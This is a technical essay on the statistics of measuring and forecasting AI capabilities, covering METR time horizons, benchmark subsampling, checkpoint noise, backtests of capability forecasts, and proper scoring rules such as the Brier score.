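|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 10.1 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 1.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 3.0 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |

For the strong model, the shallower curve stays higher beyond three hours, so it reaches 50% later. Removing the penalty cuts the model's 50% horizon by 18%. METR reports cuts of up to 20% for recent models. For earlier models, it reports smaller changes in 50% horizons and larger changes in 80% horizons. The weak model's 50% horizon rises by more than a fifth in the example, which exaggerates the effect on weak models.

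### One slope for every model

METR compared its curve with alternatives by leaving out one task family at a time. For each AI model and family, it fitted each curve to the model's attempts on the other families and predicted the model's success rates on the omitted one. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be very similar, which would have made single omitted tasks too easy to predict. It then compared the predictions with the real success rates, using squared error and likelihood.

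A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models did best on both measures. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions improved as the pull got stronger, and an infinitely strong pull would give every model the same slope.

A shared slope is wrong for any model whose success rate falls faster or more slowly than average as tasks get longer. But METR has to estimate individual slopes from a limited number of tasks, and the test suggests that noise in those estimates causes more error than the bias from sharing a slope. For Opus 4.6, METR's published percentages imply that sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon by about 30%, to around 8 hours 20 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by about 37%, to around 1 hour 36 minutes. Across all the alternatives METR tried, this model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5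 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

Differences of this size could decide whether a model crosses a threshold, even though the attempts and tasks are the same. If a developer had set an alarm at a 50% horizon of 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would have triggered it with its own slope but not with the shared one. If the alarm had been set at an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, Opus 4.6 would have triggered it only with the shared slope.

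The test favours the shared slope for predicting success rates on tasks like those in the suite, on average over many AI models. The test is weaker evidence about the strongest model's 50% horizon. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the curve beyond that length, and a curve can predict success on the shorter tasks well but still cross 50% at the wrong task length.

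### Noise in the task lengths

The task lengths are estimates too. According to METR, about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. When no human attempt succeeded or nobody tried, researchers estimated the length themselves, and about 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4.

These errors bias the horizon estimates rather than cancelling out. The longest recorded task lengths are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. A strong model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it has done, which raises its 50% horizon. Among the short tasks, one recorded as taking ten minutes may really take an hour. Failures on such tasks make a model look unreliable on short work and lower its 80% horizon.

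Nobody can remove the noise to see what the horizons would have been without it, so METR added more. It created 200 copies of the data at each of several noise levels, with extra random errors in the task lengths, and fitted the curve to every copy. It then fitted the relationship

horizon with extra noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already present. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates back to data without noise. Statisticians call this method SIMEX, for simulation and extrapolation.

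For Opus 4.6 with its own slope, this adjustment lowers the 50% horizon by 36% and raises the 80% horizon by 9%. The table gives METR's adjusted values for four curves. The unadjusted values are calculated from METR's percentages, except for the 11 hours 59 minutes. The ceiling in the second row caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and is used here to model failure at a task instead of death.

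| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | After adjustment | 80% horizon | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11h 59m | 7h 38m | 1h 10m | 1h 16m |
| Logistic, own slope, ceiling | 11h 13m | 7h 4m | 1h 17m | 1h 25m |
| Weibull | 11h 10m | 6h 49m | 1h 8m | 1h 14m |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8h 20m | 7h 51m | 1h 36m | 1h 30m |

The highest 50% horizon is 44% above the lowest before the adjustment and 15% above it afterwards. The shared slope hardly changes, probably because noise cannot flatten the curve of a single model at the edge of the suite when all models must share one slope. Sharing a slope may therefore have already corrected for part of this noise.

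All four adjusted values rely on the same assumptions about the noise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the 50% horizon ranged from none to an increase of 150%. METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which shortened every task above 8 hours to exactly 8, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

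METR reported in its earlier note that random errors in the human times barely affected the results. This can still hold for the long-run trend, since the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. METR found little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but an error that lengthens only the newest models' horizons would make recent progress look faster than it was.

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Leaving out the 34 tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor on four of those. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.)

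Most of the alternative estimates fall inside these wide intervals, but the intervals measure only variance. METR calculates them by resampling tasks and attempts and fitting the same kind of curve each time. If the curve adds a bias, as it did with the penalty, every fit contains that bias.

### Estimating a benchmark from a few questions

Evaluators also accept bias to save money. Running one large model on the HELM collection of benchmarks took 4,200 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). Reporting the average score on a few dozen random questions is cheaper and unbiased, but noisy. With 50 questions and a true score of 50%, the standard deviation of that average is about 7 percentage points.

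Past results can reduce the noise. If earlier models have answered the whole benchmark, we can fit a regression that relates their answers on those 50 questions to their full scores, then use it to predict a new model's full score from its answers to the same questions. Like the mixture in the threshold example, this prediction uses earlier models' scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one test, they fitted the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted the methods on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points.

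| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, the regression is far more accurate than the plain average. On stronger models, the regression's error is about three times the plain average's with 50 questions and more than five times with 200. Asking more questions reduces variance, and the plain average's error falls by more than half between 50 and 200 questions. The regression's error falls only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, which suggests most of it is bias.

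The other two methods do better. GP-IRT estimates how hard each question is and combines this with a weighted average of the model's answers. AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) starts from the plain average and corrects for a sample of questions that happens to be too easy or too hard. It uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model would do on every question. If the predicted score is higher on the questions asked than on the rest, the sample was probably too easy, and the method lowers the estimate. Bad predictions make this correction less useful, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows. On stronger models, AIPW's error was only 13% lower than the plain average's with 50 questions and 2% lower with 200.

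Zhang and colleagues' averaged results contradict another claim they make, that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even on similar models. With 100 questions, the plain average has an error of 3.3 points, while the best method, a regression on a carefully searched set of questions, has an error of 2.7 points with only 50.

### Which new models break the prediction

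Even a better regression can do worse than a plain average when it is tested on stronger models than those it was fitted on. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a method that chooses questions that predict the total score well and overlap little with each other, then fits a regression that also takes account of pairs of questions. With 10% of the questions and 30 earlier models, the method had an RMSE of 1.9 points on similar models, against 3.5 for the plain average. When it was fitted on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, its RMSE rose to 11.4 points, against 3.8 for the plain average. Fitting it on the bottom 70% instead reduced its RMSE only to 8.6.

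Comparing RMSE with MAE gives a clue to what kind of error this is. If errors follow a normal distribution with no bias, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE, and for the method of Bowyer and colleagues the ratio on similar models is 1.26. On stronger models it is 1.08. The errors are then nearly all the same size, as they would be if one large bias dominated. (The published figures are averages over seven benchmarks, so this is only a rough check.)

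The bias is probably downwards. Even on similar models, Bowyer and colleagues found that their predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. An evaluator who used such a method to check whether a new, much stronger model had reached a danger threshold could underestimate its score by about ten points and fail to give a warning.

The method also ranks strong models less accurately, which a bias common to all of them would not cause. It puts 8% of pairs in the wrong order among similar models and 24% among stronger ones, compared with 12% for the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a model far better than those used for fitting may pass every question in the chosen subset, so its answers would not show how much better it is.

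Other kinds of novelty matter less. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as all of Meta's, and then predicted those models' scores, the RMSE stayed at 1.9. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking? (2025)* examines how large the performance gap between two models must be for a small subset of questions to tell them apart. The required gap was almost the same for new questions of the same kind, as long as the subset was drawn from the whole benchmark.

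Two later papers use past results more broadly. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) shows how to learn from old responses even when the earlier models answered different questions. More such data can reduce variance, but if it all comes from weaker models, the method still has to extrapolate to stronger ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores and uses disagreement between predictors to help judge how reliable each prediction is. Disagreement can reveal variance, but predictors with the same bias can agree and all be wrong.

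### Noise from the training run

A score can also vary because the model itself changes. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the last 30 checkpoints of a small model differed by up to 1.7 points on one science benchmark, although the questions were always the same. They define two quantities for each benchmark:

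signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models

noise = standard deviation / average score, across one model's last checkpoints

Developers often compare training datasets by training a small model on each and assuming that the ranking will hold for larger models. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 datasets, using models of up to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at a billion. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets correctly, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

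Noise also limits how accurate a forecast can be. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, the error was usually larger on benchmarks where the large model's score was noisier (a correlation of 0.65 across 30 benchmarks). They argue that an error smaller than this noise can only be luck. If a score moves by 2% between checkpoints, we can't conclude that a prediction within 0.5% of the last checkpoint's score is more accurate than one within 1.5%.

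The simplest remedy is to average the last few checkpoints. This improved the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter model on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. It probably adds little bias, since models change slowly at the end of training.

Two other remedies change what the score measures. One keeps only the subtasks with the highest ratio of signal to noise. For MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, 16 of the 57 subtasks gave a better ratio than the full set and raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 2.6 percentage points. But the average over those 16 is a biased estimate of the average over all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate low quality, because 10 of the 20 subtasks with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

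The other remedy replaces the share of correct answers with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the proportion of pairs that the small models ranked correctly from 51%, about chance, to 90%, which is a large gain for choosing a training dataset. But a model can assign the reference answer a higher probability without being able to solve the problem, and averaging over more questions or checkpoints does not remove this source of error.

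## Can past errors tell rival capability forecasts apart?

Forecasters usually choose between methods by running a backtest. They fit each method on earlier data, score its predictions on later data they already have, and forecast with the method that had the lowest error. This works if the gap between the methods' errors is larger than chance would produce, and if the errors in the test resemble those in the real forecast. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI, because there are few leading models and forecasts usually reach much further ahead than the tests.

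### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks. Every method starts from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The direct methods fit an S-shaped curve from that input to the benchmark score. The indirect methods first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Another, PC-1, is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

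Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it on the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points for frontier models only. A model counts as frontier if it scored at least as well as every model released earlier or trained with less computation.

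| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which predicts from release date through Elo. They did so because most leading developers no longer publish their training computation, and PC-1 requires each model's scores on many benchmarks, while almost every leading model has an Elo rating. The method's RMSE in the backtest was 1.3 points higher than the best method's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They warn that these errors are noisy because so few models are on the frontier.

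The ranking also depends on which models the test includes. In a separate test on all models, a curve fitted to training computation had an RMSE of 10.2 points, and one fitted to release date had an RMSE of 14.6 points. On frontier models, release date did better than training computation on two of the three routes.

Some of the test windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. Over two months, even a forecast of no change might do well. None of the six methods is such a forecast, so an RMSE of 8.2 points doesn't show how much the best method improves on one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does include a no-change forecast, which it calls "persistence", and compares it with five methods that model the trend.

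### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. One assumes a model works with a simple scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. The other also uses the best publicly reported results, which often come from scaffolds designed for one benchmark. The outcomes are the best scores at the end of 2025.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
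|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a simple scaffold | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Forecast with the best public scaffolds | 87% | 66% | none |
| Outcome | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |

Only the forecasts with the best public scaffolds are comparable with these outcomes. The AI Digest survey's rules for Cybench, which *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces for a prediction market, allow tools and scaffolds within realistic limits. The errors are then +6.1 points for SWE-bench Verified and −16 for Cybench. (In one place the paper gives 85% for SWE-bench Verified, which would make that error +4.1.)

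On these two benchmarks, the method has an RMSE of 12.1 points, compared with 15.0 for the survey and 8.7 for Metaculus. The method's 12.1 is higher than the 9.5 points it had in the backtest, but two errors are too few to tell whether it did worse than expected.

The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than these gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points, which is almost five times the forecast's error. The curve for the best public results therefore reflects improvements in both models and scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that developers had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. If that effort later increased, a curve fitted to the early results would have been too low, which may explain part of the 16-point miss.

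They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out a new kind of model that uses more computation to reason before it answers. That omission could help explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

We can learn little from a very wide interval, as a forecast for RE-Bench shows. The central forecast was that models would reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year before the central forecast but inside the interval. The forecast assumed little effort on scaffolds, so comparing it with the best score overstates the error.

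### Testing a difference in error

In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the standard test of whether one forecaster is more accurate than another. The test looks at the difference between their errors in each case. With squared error, the difference in case i is

dᵢ = (error of A)² − (error of B)²

The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. In a large sample, a value beyond about ±2 would be surprising if the two forecasts were equally accurate. The standard error has to allow for any correlation between cases, which can arise when forecasts cover overlapping months.

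For the AI Digest survey and Metaculus, the differences on the four benchmarks are −36 for SWE-bench Verified, +334 for Cybench, +158 for OSWorld and −364 for FrontierMath. Their average is 23 in Metaculus's favour, with a standard error of 150, so the test statistic is 0.15. Even if we treat the four benchmarks as independent, the 95% interval runs from −453 to +499. If the average and spread stayed the same, we would need more than 600 independent benchmarks to establish that Metaculus was better.

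Pairing the errors often makes a comparison more precise. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two forecasters' squared errors, and r is the correlation between them, then

variance of d = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

Forecasters who struggle with the same cases have a high r. With equal standard deviations and an r of 0.9, the standard error is less than a third of what it would be with independent errors. Similarly, METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models' time horizons have somewhat smaller error bars than the horizons themselves, because the models' results are correlated. But pairing widens the interval for the survey and Metaculus, which made their largest misses on different benchmarks and so have an r of −0.56.

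A fair comparison also requires forecasts made with the same information. In the survey, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th out of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. The overall ranking includes people who already knew about a large jump in two of the benchmark scores when they answered.

### A result that depends on the statistical method

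Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a paired comparison with many more cases, using the scores of 96 configurations of AI models (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, such as GDPval, imitate paid or practical work. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the scores on the other eleven. One predictor used a single index, the average of the eleven scores. The other used three factors, weighted combinations that represent groups of benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

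With ridge regression, a linear method, predictions from the three factors had an MSE 0.037 lower than predictions from the index, on a scale where each benchmark has a standard deviation of 1. The RMSE fell from 0.474 to 0.433. The 95% interval for the difference in MSE was 0.019 to 0.055. Zhu calculated it by drawing 96 configurations at random, with repeats allowed, 2,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the average differences in squared error. The gain was almost the same, 0.038, when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

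But the advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predict a score through a series of yes-or-no splits. The factors' MSE was higher than the index's by 0.23 with one such method and 0.18 with another. Zhu gives these results less weight because the tree methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression from either set of inputs. That is a good reason to prefer the ridge result when the aim is the best prediction. But the published interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling models, and switching to decision trees changes the result by several times the interval's width.

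The choice of baseline matters even more. Zhu also tried predicting from the leading factor alone, which gave an RMSE of 0.950. If that factor had been the single index, the gain from using three factors would have been about 0.7 instead of 0.037.

This comparison also provides little evidence about forecasting over time. Zhu divided the models into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so newer models helped to predict older ones. The predictions closest to a real forecast used only a model's release timing and size, and had an RMSE of 0.741.

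### Why the winner's score is too good

When several methods compete, the one with the lowest error was usually both good and lucky. Its score therefore tends to understate its future error, even if each method's score is an unbiased estimate on its own.

Suppose six methods all have a true RMSE of 11 points, and chance adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measured RMSE. The lowest measured RMSE will average about 8.5 points. If the chance errors instead have a correlation of 0.75, because all six methods are tested on the same cases, the lowest will average about 9.7. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which reduces this underestimate but doesn't remove it.

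The effect grows with more competitors. If the scores of 413 equally skilled forecasters differed only by independent, normally distributed luck, the best would typically be about three standard deviations better than average. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer finished 10th in the 2025 survey, but it lists only staff who agreed to share their names, and people who did badly may have been less willing to agree. Scores on the 2026 survey would be better evidence of forecasters' skill, if we choose whom to follow before the results arrive.

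Zhu avoids part of this problem by tuning each method on one portion of the data and scoring it on another. The main comparison also uses ridge regression for both predictors, instead of picking the best statistical method for each. But the original plan did not specify ridge regression, and Zhu reports that this method had the lowest error for both predictors.

Economists often have enough history for a cleaner check, in which they choose a method using one period and test it on a later one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a search for better ways to combine forecasts of euro-area growth. The search used 65 quarters through 2016, and the final test used the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025. The paper also gives RMSE without the four quarters of 2020, the first year of the COVID pandemic.

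The January 2026 forecasts were a fresh test of only the method Pimpale and colleagues had chosen. The team did not publish forecasts from the other five methods for the same benchmarks, so we can't tell from the outcomes whether the backtest had ranked the methods correctly.

### How much five similar forecasts are worth

Forecasters who share data and assumptions also tend to share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

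(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts whose average would have the same variance:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 have an effective sample size of 5/3.8, or about 1.3. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.4 here.

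Different forecasts can share the same errors. For the end of 2025, the forecasts from Pimpale and colleagues, the AI Digest survey and Metaculus were all too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Two benchmarks are too few to estimate how correlated the errors are, but the three forecasts are clearly not independent evidence about how predictable AI progress is. They may all have relied on the same published scores.

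The formula also applies to repeated test runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If repeated attempts by the same model at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A second attempt therefore often gives the same result as the first. By the formula, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.7 would count as about 1.4 independent attempts. When Nguyen and Fithian compare ways of estimating horizons, they calculate their intervals from the 79 task families instead of from single attempts.

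The correlation between benchmark scores is the wrong input for this formula because it describes how scores vary between models. Scores on different benchmarks rise together largely because newer models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, the average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79. With that value, the formula would give twelve benchmarks an effective sample size of 1.2, as if a forecaster tested on all twelve had been tested on little more than one.

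A forecaster who predicts this shared improvement correctly makes errors only on what is specific to each benchmark, and those errors may be independent. One who misjudges it will be wrong in the same direction on most benchmarks. How strongly the errors are correlated therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the scores. A test of which forecaster is better needs the correlation between the differences dᵢ. Estimating this correlation takes many forecasts over several periods, and the benchmark forecasts for 2025 cover only one.

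### Four curves that agree about the past

METR's time horizons are the most widely used data for predicting when AI systems will be able to do very long tasks. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the results behind these time horizons. All four had a Brier score of about 0.067 for predicting whether an attempt would succeed. Moss also used the log score to estimate how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss treats the curves as fitting equally well.

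The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss takes the 125-year level from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI will automate coding.

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic, with accelerating growth | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
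| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating, with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Moss considers even these intervals too narrow, because the calculation treats the human time for each task as known exactly.

A bend in a growth curve can be too small to detect in the data but have a large effect later. In an invented example, the data cover two years, and the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is Moss's estimate for the exponential curve. A rival curve adds 0.3(t² − 1/3) doublings, where t is the number of years from the middle of the data. Within the two years, the curves never differ by more than 15%. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of 2 in each direction, so nobody could tell the curves apart. Half a year after the data end, the curves differ by only a factor of 1.5. Three years after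 the data end, they differ by a factor of 26.

Another reason Moss's Brier score is a weak test of the growth curve is that the analysis allows each AI model to be better or worse than the trend for its release date. If a curve is a little too low for some model, this adjustment makes up the difference, and the predicted chance of success on each task barely changes. The score therefore mainly measures how well the analysis describes models and tasks already in the data.

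Improving the horizon estimates doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates predict success on new families of tasks better than those from an existing method, but they didn't use release dates in the fit. They also found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite.

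Commenting on Moss's post, a METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that probably only the exponential curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted the curves to METR's older and newer results combined, and the fits differed even less than before. Moss still prefers the newer results, because the trend bends at about the point where they begin and no single smooth curve fits the bend well. A longer history can rule out some curves, as the METR researcher argued, but if growth changed once, data from before the change may be little help in predicting what comes next.

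The comments also dispute Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For the latest model in the debate, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was 5. Moss had assumed that METR's figure was for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and that counting unusually hard tasks would shorten it. METR replied that its curve already reflects success on tasks of all difficulties, and Moss withdrew that description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had done a similar analysis and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's figure was so low partly because it included tasks whose human times were only rough estimates.

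*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that a plateau is plausible. The fit shows that the data are consistent with a plateau, but gives little reason to expect one. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart still shows exponential growth up to Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026. That counts against an early plateau, but a later one is still possible.

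Future results could tell some of these curves apart. If a model reached a one-month 50% horizon before March 2028, that result would fall outside Moss's interval for exponential growth but could fall inside the intervals for the accelerating curves. But METR's longest tasks take a human about 30 hours, so its current suite could not measure a horizon that long.

### When the outcome itself is wrong

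An error in the outcome affects the score of even a perfect forecast. Let u be the measurement error in the outcome. If u averages zero and is independent of the forecast's true error, then

measured MSE = true MSE + variance of u

If the measured outcomes had random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, two forecasters with true RMSEs of 3 and 5 points would have measured RMSEs of 5 and 6.4. The better forecaster would still have the lower expected score, but the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.4.

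In a particular case, the same measurement error can help one forecaster and hurt another. If the forecasts are a and b, an error of u in the outcome changes the difference between their squared errors by −2(a − b)u. For FrontierMath, the survey predicted 40% and Metaculus 59.8%. If the outcome of 40.7% were 6 points too low, correcting it would reduce the survey's advantage from 364 to 127 squared points. An error of that size is possible, since two organisations' scores for o3 on this benchmark differed by about as much. The correction would also increase Metaculus's average lead across the four benchmarks from 23 to 82 squared points.

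Measurement errors don't average out to zero when the outcome is the best score among many models. The top score is more likely than the others to come from a lucky run, so it tends to be too high. Forecasts scored against it then look lower, relative to the models' true performance, than they were.

Small measurement errors can be irrelevant when a forecasting question has broad answer categories. One Cybench task was missing, so it was unclear whether the best model would have solved 32 or 33 of the 40. The prediction market on the survey's question grouped 30 to 34 solved tasks into a single answer, so either result would have settled it the same way.

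Flawed tasks cause a systematic error. If 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, as earlier analyses suggest, and the best model failed all of them, its score on the remaining tasks would be higher than its overall 80.9%. The table shows how the forecast errors would change, in percentage points.

| Share of flawed tasks | Best score on the rest | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest survey | Metaculus |
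|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9% | +6.1 | +7.1 | +9.3 |
| 5% | 85.2% | +1.8 | +2.8 | +5.0 |
| 10% | 89.9% | −2.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |

If 10% of the tasks are flawed, correcting for them reverses the order of the three forecasts. But replacing the original outcome with a corrected score would be unfair, because the forecasters were asked to predict something slightly different. Some expected scores to level off near 90% and may already have allowed for flawed tasks.

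A new version of a benchmark can change the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizons and found a slope of 1.206 between the logarithms of the two sets of values. A horizon that is twice as long on the old version is therefore about 2.3 times as long on the new one. If a forecaster correctly predicted a doubling every seven months on the old version, the new version would show a doubling about every 5.8 months, and the forecast would look too slow. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

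Some benchmark revisions are easier to adjust for. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found that their scores fell by a nearly constant amount in log-odds, but not in percentage points. A forecaster could therefore convert a forecast for MMLU into one for MMLU-Pro by subtracting a fixed amount from its log-odds, although an estimate of that amount from only six systems is uncertain.

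## What do Brier and log scores reward in probability forecasts?

The capability forecasts compared so far were mostly single numbers, but risk forecasts are usually probabilities, which forecasters score with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is a mean squared error in which every outcome is 0 or 1, so the results about MSE apply to it exactly. The log score differs greatly from the Brier score at small probabilities, and the two can rank the same risk forecasts in opposite orders.

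### The best probability to report

Squared error rewards forecasts of the mean, and the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is its probability. If an event has a true chance π and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

(p − π)² + π(1 − π)

which is lowest at p = π. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

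Probability forecasts should vary less than the outcomes do. If a forecaster's average probability matched the share of events that happened, and the forecasts varied as much as the outcomes, every forecast would have to be 0% or 100%.

The log score is proper too. Its expected value exceeds the lowest possible value by

π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p))

which is zero only when p = π. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it only as a sanity check.

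### Calibration error, resolution and outcome uncertainty

In 1973, Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability P, and let f be the share of events in a group that happened and ō the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (P − f)² over all forecasts.
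- Resolution is the average of (f − ō)².
- Outcome uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten events, one of which happens, and a 60% chance to each of ten others, nine of which happen. Half of the twenty events happened, so outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The forecasts differ from the groups' actual frequencies of 10% and 90% by 0.1 and 0.3, so the calibration error is the average of 0.1² and 0.3², or 0.05. Both frequencies differ from the overall 50% by 0.4, so resolution is 0.4², or 0.16. The Brier score is 0.05 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.14.

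Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, here 10% or 90%, lowers the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.09, and that drop is the calibration error. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and the difference between that and 0.09 is the resolution. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score can be split this way.

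Good calibration alone is little evidence that a forecast is useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites wins although each was given 10%. But Murphy's formula adds only 0.0005 to the Brier score for calibration error and subtracts 0.0019 for resolution, so the second forecaster scores better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

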